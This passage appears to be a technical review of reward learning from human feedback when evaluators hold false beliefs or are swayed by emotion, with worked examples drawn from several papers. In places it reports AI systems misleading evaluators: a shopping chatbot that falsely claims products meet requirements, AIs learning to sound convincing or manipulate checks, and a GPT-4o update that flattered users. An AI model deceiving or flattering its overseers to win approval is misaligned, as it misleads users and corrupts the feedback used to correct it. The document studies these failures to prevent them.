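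Lang and Forré call the belief model *complete* when the ambiguity is zero, which means the evaluator's scores determine the return exactly. This is the case if the actual features of every possible trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she believed were present in the observations. She need not be right about any particular observation, as long as her beliefs together vary enough to separate the features that matter.

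### A vulnerability that the evaluator misses

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who scores blocks of code for four features. The following version uses invented weights of −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The feature columns contain her beliefs, and the scores follow from them.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
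|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 5 contains a vulnerability, but she has not noticed it. The developer knows the table but not her weights, and can work out most of the weights from her scores. Block 5's score implies a weight of 3 for validity. Block 2's score then implies −2 for a syntax error, block 3's implies 1 for simplicity, and block 4's is consistent with both. But the vulnerability column is all zeros, so its weight never affects a score and could be −5 or +100. A learning system that happened to learn +100 would train an AI to write insecure code, and nothing in the evaluator's feedback would rule that weight out.

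Now add one block in which she does notice a vulnerability:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Validity is worth 3, so the vulnerability must be worth −5. The evaluator gave block 5 a score of 3, but by her own values it deserves −2, so the developer can also correct that score. Her mistake about the block no longer matters, even though it remains.

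A preference-only model handles the same scores badly. If it uses the actual features, then before block 1 arrives, it estimates that she gives vulnerabilities exactly zero weight, because block 5 contains one and its score fits validity alone. The belief model leaves that weight uncertain, which is safer if the developer acts on the uncertainty. After block 1 arrives, the preference-only model has two blocks with identical features and scores of 3 and −2. A least-squares fit averages the two scores and puts the vulnerability at −2.5, half its real weight.

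The belief model yields the same weights if she only compares the five blocks, because the differences between her beliefs still separate the four features. This may not hold in other cases, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in her scores, which can cause real errors about value when trajectories contain different total amounts of features.

Prior knowledge can replace missing observations. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice scores stories based on their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories reveal the weight she gives each feature. If the developer already knows that her weight for scariness is the exact opposite of her weight for moral lessons, three stories are enough. If that assumption is false, the developer would infer the wrong weights and see no sign of the error.

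If evaluators never notice a certain kind of fault, their judgements contain no information about how much they would mind it, and neither more feedback nor better statistics can fix this. The requirement that evaluators sometimes notice the fault is easy to meet for code vulnerabilities, which experts do sometimes find. It may be much harder to meet for the work of an AI that is far more capable than its evaluators.

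### Getting by without the exact belief model

No developer knows exactly which features an evaluator thinks in, so Lang and Forré looked for a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and judgements that the other can. A developer who uses a complete model that covers the evaluator's real one will infer her true return without identifying her actual features.

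Their example is a simplified robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from one side, so she can tell whether the hand is to the left or right of the button, but not whether the two line up in the other direction. She thinks in terms of whether the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. The developer's model tracks exact positions. It covers her model because exact positions determine everything she cares about.

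Whether the model is complete depends on what else the developer assumes. If the developer knows that only presses can have value, and also assumes that turning or mirroring the scene does not change its value, the ambiguity disappears and the evaluator's feedback shows that only presses on the button count. Without the assumption about turning and mirroring, the model could reward a press in one position and equally penalise it in the mirror-image position. The evaluator cannot tell these positions apart, so the reward and the penalty cancel out in her judgements. A more general model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it also tends to leave more ambiguity.

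For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose to build the covering model from a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model such as those behind chatbots. It would work like this:

1. Give the foundation model the complete trajectory and record its internal activations, which serve as the actual features.
2. Give an adapted version of the model only what the evaluator saw. Its activations serve as her believed features.
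3. Fit weights to the second set of activations so that they reproduce her judgements.
4. Apply the same weights to the first set of activations to score what the AI really did.

The proposal draws some support from interpretability research, which has found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of a model's activations. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal and describe it as preliminary.

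They consider its most precarious assumption to be the one in the second step, that the adapted model shares the evaluator's blind spots in its activations and not merely in its answers. To achieve this, they suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable version from partway through training. But researchers have sometimes been able to read the truth of a statement from a model's activations even when the model's output was false. A model told to play a fooled evaluator may also go on representing the truth internally. In the running example, its activations would then encode that report B is wrong, and the fit would go back towards −1.6. However, one model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed activations that predicted their brain activity, which is some evidence for the assumption.

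The assumption is much safer when the evaluator's only disadvantage is a restricted view, and a more capable reader would learn nothing more from what she saw. Developers can then use one unadapted model for both steps. This is nearly the same as standard RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what she saw while it is learning from her judgements. If it also received the hidden parts during training, it would learn to associate her approval with things she never knew about.

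### How errors in the assumed beliefs carry over

Even a good belief model will be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. These errors are smaller when the evaluator's beliefs separate the features more clearly. In the running example, suppose the developer assumes the evaluator's confidence in report B is 0.85 when it is really 0.9. The inferred weight of correctness is then 1.6 / 0.35, or about 4.6, which is close enough to 4 for many purposes. But if her real confidence is 0.6 and the developer assumes 0.55, the inferred weight is 8. The error in the assumed confidence is still 0.05, but it changes the inferred weight far more because she sees little difference between the reports. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing pairs of reports about which she has clearly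 different beliefs.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, extended the theory to beliefs that must be estimated from data over many steps. These beliefs are the learning system's own probabilities for a hidden state, which may include what a user believes or wants. The system updates them after each observation, using an imperfect model of how the hidden state changes. Zolnouri and Cayci divide the error in the inferred values into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as more arrive. The second comes from the imperfect model, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable.

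An imperfect model adds a new error at every update, so the errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition under which they don't:

expected error after t steps ≤ c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

Here c is larger when the model is less accurate, and α must be below 1. The expected error never exceeds 2c if α is 0.5, or 10c if α is 0.9. The value of α is low when the hidden state quickly becomes independent of its past, so that old errors stop mattering.

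This condition is demanding. If the observations produced by any two hidden states overlap by half, the states that follow them must overlap by more than 60 per cent. A permanent fact, such as whether report B is correct, does not meet the condition, because it never becomes independent of its past. In such cases the theorem does not rule out errors building up, though they may not. Even so, a developer who has collected plenty of comparisons will usually gain more from improving the measurement of beliefs than from collecting more comparisons.

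### Correcting the belief instead of modelling it

A developer can also try to give the evaluator true beliefs before she judges. If she learns that report A is correct and report B is not, she goes back to picking A 95 per cent of the time, and even a preference-only model infers the right weight.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this by delaying the judgement. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who cannot see the product specifications that the chatbot can. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so her rating depends on what the chatbot has led her to expect. In their method, the shopper first makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator then rates the advice knowing that outcome. When a customer required a television with 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that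 two had it, while the one trained with simulated outcomes truthfully replied that none did.

A language model stood in for the evaluator during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
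| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would not have known that one chatbot was much worse. However, the researchers gave the participants their shopping requirements, and a single fact showed whether the purchase was a mistake. The consequences of advice about a career or a medical treatment take years to appear and are much harder to simulate.

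The simulation does not have to be perfect. It does not use the conversation to predict the outcome, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by inflating the prediction. Errors in the simulation can still teach the chatbot something false about which products are good, but they do not reward it for misleading people, which was the main problem with immediate ratings.

In *AI-assisted evaluation*, another AI helps the evaluator notice what she would otherwise miss. Lang and Forré cite earlier studies in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. In another version, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges the debate. Studies of this method found that training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In Lang and Forré's terms, successful assistance makes the believed features equal to the actual ones, which removes the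 ambiguity. But the evaluator may not be able to trust the assistant, since her beliefs now depend on a second AI that may also have learned to sound convincing. One response is to have a further AI criticise the critic, and debate extends this by having each AI criticise the other's arguments.

Correction is preferable when a reliable check exists and takes little effort compared with the harm of a wrong judgement. For example, running a program's full test suite spares the developer from guessing what the evaluator believes. It also works for faults the evaluator would never notice on her own, which give a belief model nothing to learn from. The check should not depend on anything the AI in training can influence, or the AI may learn to manipulate the check as well.

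Modelling the evaluator's beliefs is preferable to correcting them when correction would come too late or take too long. Developers cannot go back and inform the people who produced an existing dataset, though they may be able to estimate what those people believed. Developers cannot always explain a long proof or a large codebase to an evaluator in the few minutes she has. Modelling also makes sense when the only available assistant is less trustworthy than an estimate of her errors.

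If a correction only partly succeeds, the evaluator's beliefs still need to be modelled. Suppose a fact-check raises her confidence in report A to 0.8 and lowers her confidence in report B to 0.3. She now picks A 73 per cent of the time, which looks like a success. But a preference-only model would estimate the weight she gives to correctness at 2, when it is actually 4. A developer who asks for her confidence after the fact-check can recover the correct weight.

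Many projects could therefore use both methods. A developer might record what evaluators believe about a small random sample of items, then pay for thorough checks of those items. The developer could use the results to learn which faults people miss and how often, and build a belief model to correct the much larger number of quick judgements. Lang and colleagues mention a related approach of finding the best mix of expensive judgements based on full information and cheap ones based on partial information. The sample has to be recent, because training changes what the AI does and therefore which mistakes evaluators make.

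## Modelling what the evaluator believes about the AI's abilities and the world

An evaluator can see and understand everything the AI did and still judge it from a false belief. The behaviour she sees usually ends before its consequences arrive, so she has to guess what would have happened next. Her guess depends on how capable she thinks the AI is and how she thinks the world works. Feature beliefs cover neither, because they concern only the behaviour she is shown. For example, if an AI programmer begins a job by rewriting a whole module, she may approve only if she expects it to finish the job.

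*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a driver who can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the driver is skilled.

In an example with invented numbers, arriving is worth 10 to the evaluator, each minute of driving is worth −1, and a crash is worth −20. She compares two one-minute clips. In one, the car turns onto the cliff road, which will take two more minutes. In the other, it turns onto an inland road, which will take five. If the driver never crashes, the rest of the trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8 after the cliff clip and 10 − 5 = 5 after the inland clip. But if she thinks this driver has a 20 per cent chance of going over the edge, the cliff road is worth only 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2.4 to her. She should prefer the cliff road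 only if she thinks the chance of a crash is below about 11 per cent.

### Three rules for scoring a clip

The simplest rule adds up the *rewards* in the clip, meaning the value gained or lost at each step. Christiano and colleagues used this summed-reward rule, as did nearly all later work. The total loss is one minute in both clips, so the rule predicts that she will choose each clip half the time.

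Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call the shortfall *regret*:

regret = best value available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best value available at the end)

The best value available at the junction is −1 + 8 = 7. The cliff clip has a regret of 7 − (−1 + 8) = 0, and the inland clip has a regret of 7 − (−1 + 5) = 3. The evaluator tends to choose the clip with less regret.

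Dandekar and colleagues keep this calculation but replace the perfect driver with the driver the evaluator imagines. The value at the end of the cliff clip then drops from 8 to 2.4. The value at the start also changes, but it cancels out when the two clips are compared because both start at the same junction.

| Rule | What it assumes about the rest of the drive | Cliff clip's lead | Chance she picks the cliff clip |
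|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Nothing, since only the clip counts | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | A perfect driver takes over | 3 | 95% |
| Belief-based | The driver she imagines carries on | −2.6 | 7% |

There is good evidence that people consider what will happen after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the scrape is the only damage in either clip, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

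To test the two rules, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips of a delivery van moving around a grid, and analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's prospects. The regret rule also predicted their choices better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither rule predicted individual choices well, though. The regret rule typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, and summed reward gave them about 54 per cent.

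Regret also has a theoretical advantage, because Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by the regret rule always reveal which behaviour is optimal. Comparisons made by summed reward can fail to do so. Suppose a task ends when the AI reaches a goal, and each step before then has a reward of −1. If a developer's estimate of every reward is too high by 2, each step appears to earn 1, and the best plan under that estimate is never to reach the goal. Comparing clips of equal length by summed reward cannot reveal this error, because it raises both totals by the same amount. Comparing them by regret can, because the error changes which actions are best.

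The proof and the rule both assume that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which made this assumption somewhat harder to meet. But they also taught participants the rules and payoffs through practice games and removed those who scored poorly on a test of understanding, whereas evaluators who judge the work of an unfamiliar AI get no such preparation.

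### What the wrong imagined driver costs

Suppose the evaluator picks the cliff clip 7 per cent of the time, and a developer who knows what arriving and crashing are worth to her wants to infer the cost c of a minute. Under the regret rule both roads lead safely to the destination and the inland one takes three minutes longer, so

3c = −2.6

and c is about −0.9. She seems to enjoy sitting in the car. A developer who knows that she expects a crash 20 per cent of the time would write

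0.8 × (10 − 2c) + 0.2 × (−20) − (10 − 5c) = −2.6

and get c = 1, which is right.

Recovering her values in this way still leaves open what she ought to believe. If the AI really does drive badly, her caution is useful. If it drives well, her caution teaches it to waste time. Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should hold beliefs that match what the AI can actually do, and they prove a limit on the harm from a mismatch:

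loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the size of the mismatch, measured as the largest loss of value it can cause at any single step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. The bound relies on the assumptions that her preferences follow the belief-based rule and that training captures them accurately.

The proof works by adding up small losses. At each step, the AI takes the action that looks best given the driver she imagines, which may differ from the one that looks best given accurate beliefs. The first such choice loses at most δ, the next at most γδ, the third at most γ²δ, and these amounts sum to δ / (1 − γ). With δ at 0.1, the total loss cannot exceed 1 if γ is 0.9, or 10 if γ is 0.99. A small mistake about ability can therefore matter a great deal in a long task, though this is the worst case and the real loss may be much smaller.

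Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares, with different amounts of noise in the agent's behaviour. Simulated evaluators who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse results than those whose beliefs matched the noise. At a noise level of 0.1, however, assuming a perfect agent gave a score of 3.11, while the matching belief gave only 1.47. If the matching belief were ideal and training were exact, no other belief could score higher, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. The simulations support the claim that assuming perfection is often a mistake, but not the advice that every evaluator should imagine the AI's exact level of skill.

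*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proves that if the evaluator and the AI are both right about how the world works, a developer can use the evaluator's scores for single actions as rewards and the AI will still rank its possible strategies correctly. This holds even if the evaluator has a false belief about the AI's abilities.

The cliff road shows why this works. Turning onto it puts the car 2.6 behind, because the evaluator expects bad steering. When the car then steers better than she expected, its prospects rise from 2.4 to 8, a gain of 5.6. Over the whole drive, the cliff road therefore comes out 5.6 − 2.6 = 3 ahead, as it would for an evaluator who had expected good driving from the start.

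An AI that learns to maximise the total over the drive will therefore choose the cliff road if it can steer, while one that takes the action with the best score at the junction will turn inland. The correction also depends on evaluators having judged clips of the car on the cliff road, which they may never see if the AI has learned to avoid it. As Knox and colleagues point out, the best-known uses of the method in language models treat a whole response as a single step. If an evaluator marks down an ambitious plan because she doubts the model could carry it out, the comparison includes no later step that could show she was wrong.

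### Whether beliefs about ability change real preferences

To test this, Dandekar and colleagues primed one group of people to think of the AI driver as safe and another to think of it as unsafe, then asked for their preferences about driving. A control group got neither message. The team recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only answers that people were highly confident about.

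The preferences of the safe and unsafe groups differed (p = 0.015), a moderate effect for a simple message (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is drawn at random from each group, they are 31 percentage points more likely to differ in the expected direction than in the opposite one. However, neither group differed detectably from the control group.

The missing difference from the control group is only weak evidence that the messages had no effect. If the control group lay halfway between the other two, each gap would be about 0.15, and a study with 46 people per group would usually miss a gap that small. Without that difference, though, the study shows only that two opposite messages can make people's preferences diverge. It remains unclear which message changed them, or whether the beliefs evaluators already hold have a comparable effect.

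The exclusions are a more serious weakness, because the analysis covers only 138 of the 259 people. Excluding people who didn't follow the task is reasonable if the criterion is unrelated to the message they received, but confidence may well be related to it. A person who has just read that the car is unsafe might feel less sure about approving a risky manoeuvre, and the filter would then drop her approval while keeping another participant's disapproval. The two groups' answers would then differ partly because the filter removed different kinds of responses from each.

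Filtering out unsure answers is defensible because they are noisy and can hide a real effect. But developers train on unsure answers too, so the effect in an ordinary dataset could be smaller. The study makes it likely that beliefs about ability can influence preferences, but it is not strong enough to establish how large a correction developers should make. If a short message can shift preferences, developers will also need to decide when informing evaluators becomes manipulating them.

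### Inferring beliefs and desires together

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what the evaluator believes. Often the developer knows neither her beliefs nor her values, and has to infer both from what she does. Psychologists have studied how people do this, because everyone does it all the time.

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe a student, Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he tried anyway. Or he may have known it was closed and come to use the returns box. A strong desire for a book and a weak belief that the library is open predict the same walk as a weaker desire and a stronger belief.

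Their method considers every combination of beliefs and desires and applies Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The first term on the right is how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to act this way, assuming that people mostly take efficient routes to what they want. The second is how plausible that combination was beforehand. If Harold is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, the returns box becomes much more plausible.

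Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the idea with animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building to check the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appeared on the screen.

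Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs across 73 such scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared their average ratings with the full model and with three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
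| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at matching judgements about desires too. The movement-only model matched the ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model, so the experiment does not show that a model needs mental states to match those ratings.

The student was a cartoon with no real desires against which to check the model's inferences. A high correlation shows that the model's inferences about mental states resemble people's, but both could be wrong in the same way. People have a lifetime of practice at inferring what hungry students are thinking, but much less at inferring what evaluators are thinking when they judge an AI's work.

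In both food-truck studies, the model matched people's ratings of desires better than their ratings of beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that this is because actions reveal desires more directly than beliefs. When a woman reaches for a glass, for example, the movement shows what she wants more directly than what she thinks is in the glass.

### Several explanations for one walk

People do not always take efficient routes to what they want, so *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that can give in to temptation as well as hold false beliefs. These agents divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so a treat that was easy to resist from a distance becomes hard to resist up close.

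In one example, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café although a shorter one was available. The shorter route passes a doughnut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation. The longer route passes a noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. She may also just have wandered. The model represents how these explanations depend on each other rather than picking one. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot. If she knew that it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

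When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks in their own words, most of the explanations fell into the categories the model uses. People cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation.

In another test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Counting choices would favour doughnuts, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the two doughnut visits looked like lapses. Of 50 people, 54 per cent agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also consistent with the data. The result is still a problem for any method that equates what people choose most with what they value most, since about half the participants did not equate the two.

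When a person's beliefs, desires and susceptibility to temptation are all unknown, observing a single walk is rarely enough to determine any of them. A developer who needs one answer must either use outside knowledge or observe the person in situations where the possible explanations would lead to different behavior.

### Learning what someone thinks the world is like

Outside knowledge can take the form of a task whose goal the developer already knows. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who act sensibly given a wrong idea of how things work, such as a driver who skids because she misjudges an icy road. Most methods treat her steering as random error or conclude that she wanted to skid. Reddy and colleagues first watch a person perform tasks with known goals, so any odd behaviour must come from what the person thinks their actions will do. They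 estimate those beliefs and then use them to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

A single known task is not enough to infer what a person believes about how the world works. Suppose her only task is to steer to a flag. Her behaviour would make perfect sense if she believed that every button takes her straight there, so the data cannot rule out that absurd belief. Once she has to steer to several different flags, the same belief has to explain all her attempts, and the absurd one cannot. Reddy and colleagues also suggest assuming that her beliefs are not too far from the truth, which rules out some of the remaining possibilities.

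In a study with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the players' estimated beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. The researchers could then help the players by working out where each was trying to go and choosing the control that would actually take them there. The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, which is more plausible for a practised player than for an evaluator who is still getting to know an AI.

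Known goals also offer a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from the planner that acts on them. If the developer pays someone to reach a given flag, for instance, the developer can assume that the person wants to reach it, and then learn about the planner from their behaviour.

Marklund and Van Roy separate goals from beliefs in comparisons, without any tasks of known value. In their rule, the *bootstrapped return*, a clip's score is

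rewards in the clip + the value she expects from the state in which it ends

The developer estimates both the evaluator's rewards and her expectations from her choices, and those expectations need not be accurate. In chess, for example, an evaluator who only cares about winning will often prefer clips in which the AI captures the opponent's queen. A method that considers only summed reward learns that capturing queens is good in itself. If the method also models her expectations, it can attribute her preference to an expectation of winning.

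The rule was tested with two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought well of any clip that ended in a corner. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. With clips that ended in different places, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, even on this small grid.

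The rule still works if people ignore the future, because the developer will find that the second term is zero. It can fail if people judge the quality of each decision, as the regret rule assumes, and are wrong about the world. Suppose the robot walks into the left wall and stays where it was. An evaluator who scores results sees no progress. One who scores decisions may approve because she thinks the wall is a shortcut, and the AI then learns that walking into walls is worthwhile. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that the wording of the task can influence which they do, so developers should tell evaluators which kind of judgement they want.

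### Which behaviour tells beliefs and values apart

Observers learn little when someone takes a direct route to something in plain view. When the student walks straight to the Korean truck, they can infer that he probably likes it, but not how he ranks the other two trucks or what he thought was behind the building.

A search that takes time or effort reveals far more, especially when the person changes course after finding something out. The student's detour shows that he hoped for something better than Korean food, and his return shows that he wasn't hoping for the Lebanese truck. But the search has to turn up something informative. If he finds the second spot empty and turns back, observers cannot tell whether he was hoping for the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one. A developer could similarly let evaluators spend a little time looking up the driver's accident record. If the evaluator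 reads that the car has never crashed and switches to the cliff road, she had objected to it because of what she believed about the driver. If she still prefers the inland road, she may just like it better.

Comparing clips that end in the same state isolates the evaluator's values, because she expects the same future after both and her expectations cancel out. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, such pairs made learning faster, especially when expectations strongly influenced choices. On the cliff road, the developer would show two complete drives that both arrive safely. The cliff drive is three minutes shorter, so an evaluator who judges by results will pick it 95 per cent of the time, even if she thinks the driver was lucky, while one who judges decisions may still mark it down as reckless. Once the developer knows her values, he can use pairs that end in different places to infer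 what she expects to happen after each clip.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another, and proves that her preferences are easier to identify when she is less certain of the right answer. For example, evaluators who dread crashes will choose the same road as those who mind them only moderately if a crash is almost impossible or almost inevitable, but the two groups will choose differently at some probability in between. To infer preferences from these choices, a developer still needs to know how likely each evaluator thought a crash was, and asking her is often the easiest way to find out.

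## Deciding whether and how to model emotion

A developer may know exactly what the evaluator believes and still misread her choices, because people also respond to how an answer makes them feel. Suppose report B in the running example opens by complimenting her on her question, and the compliment adds 1 to its appeal. She still thinks B is correct with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.5. Report A is still worth 3 to her, but report B rises from 5.6 to 6.6. The gap is now −3.6, so she picks A only 2.7 per cent of the time, down from 7 per cent.

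If the developer's model includes her beliefs but not her emotions, the extra appeal has to come from something else. The weight of clarity is already known to be 1, which leaves correctness:

w × (0.5 − 0.9) + 1 × (1 − 2) = −3.6

This gives w = 6.5 instead of 4. She seems to care more about correctness than she does, because the model attributes the compliment's effect to B's apparent correctness. An AI trained on that weight would give up as many as 6.5 points of clarity for one point of correctness, although she would want it to give up at most 4.

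The developer can fix this by showing her the same two reports without the compliment. She then picks A 7 per cent of the time, so the developer estimates the value of correctness at 4 and, from the difference between the two gaps, the value of the compliment at 1. Because both percentages are close to zero, the developer needs about 400 comparisons of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the evaluator otherwise valued the two reports equally, a compliment in one of them would raise its share from 50 to 73 per cent, and about 65 comparisons of each version would be enough.

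The developer should also ask the evaluator how confident she is in each version, since flattery might make a report seem more trustworthy. Here this added trust could explain at most 0.4 of the 1, because her confidence in B can only rise from 0.9 to 1.

The test cannot show whether the 1 is a bias or a value, because her choices are the same either way. She may be annoyed to learn that a compliment swayed her, or she may like working with an encouraging assistant and want more of it.

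### Where emotion can enter the model

Researchers have given emotion three different roles. (*Affect* is the psychologists' word for the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling.)

| Role of emotion | Formula or diagram | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbance added to the answer | judgement = weights × believed features + effect of feeling + noise | Her answers shift while the feeling lasts, but her weights stay the same |
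| A signal of her values | values + beliefs + event → emotion → expression | The same event produces different emotions in people who wanted or expected different things |
| The evaluating process itself | judgement = affect(believed features, current state) + noise | Her weights change with her state, and without the feeling there is no judgement |

How a developer models an evaluator's pleasure at a compliment affects whether to subtract the compliment's effect from her feedback. Subtracting the effect makes sense if the pleasure is a disturbance. If the pleasure is a signal, subtracting it discards evidence about what she wants, and if feeling is how she evaluates, it discards part of the evaluation. One feeling can also have more than one role. Irritation at a pompous report may make her underrate its accuracy and also reveal that she values plain writing.

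### Emotion as a disturbance

Psychologists call a person "hot" when she strongly feels hunger, fear, curiosity or something similar, and "cold" when she does not. The economist George Loewenstein argued that people in one state are bad at predicting what they will want in the other. In one of his experiments, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who had not yet tried the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they underestimated how curious they would become.

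In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether a passing state also affects choices about the future. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. The options were fruit, chocolate bars and salty snacks. Half the employees chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some would receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon.

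People who were hungry when they chose a snack for later picked more unhealthy ones, although their hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived. People who would be hungry when the snack arrived also picked more unhealthy ones, which is sensible. So hunger can distort a choice or be a relevant fact about what someone will want, depending on when they feel it.

When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let people change their minds, and far more people took an unhealthy snack than had chosen one in advance. Read and van Leeuwen's explanation is that people give extra weight to immediate pleasure. In their example, a healthy option is worth 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 both times. If people halve the value of anything that is not immediate, then on the spot the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When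 people choose in advance, they halve all the values, so the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. Ratings that users give as soon as a chatbot replies resemble the choice on the spot.

The experiment varied hunger by time of day, so tiredness may have contributed. Hunger is also a bodily drive, not an emotion, and choosing a snack is very different from judging a report. *An appetite for risk?* (Festjens, Bruyneel and Dewitte) reports two failed attempts to reproduce a related finding that is often cited as evidence that hunger increases risk-taking. That finding came from a different experiment, so the failures do not count directly against the snack study.

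Hunger may change the weight people give to an option's features, rather than add a fixed amount to its appeal. In *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), hungry and well-fed people chose between pairs of snacks that varied in taste, portion size and waiting time. Hungry people gave less weight to taste and more to getting the food immediately. A developer who corrected for a state like this by subtracting a constant would still have the wrong weights.

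Moods pose a different problem because they could affect every rating a person gives. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people telephoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those called on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, apparently because people then blamed the rain for their low mood and discounted it when judging their lives.

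This became a standard example of how feelings bias judgements, but larger studies have cast doubt on it. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analysed answers from more than a million Americans and found hardly any reliable link between the weather and life satisfaction. In 2017 Lucas and others ran nine further tests of whether mood affects such judgements and found mostly small or inconsistent effects.

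A mood that adds the same amount to every rating doesn't affect comparisons between two reports, because these depend only on the difference between their ratings. A mood distorts comparisons only if it affects the two reports differently, for instance by making a tired evaluator less patient with the longer one. If evaluators instead give scores from 1 to 10, the developer would need a separate term for each session to account for mood.

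Flattery does affect the options differently, and a developer who trains on approval may reward it on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

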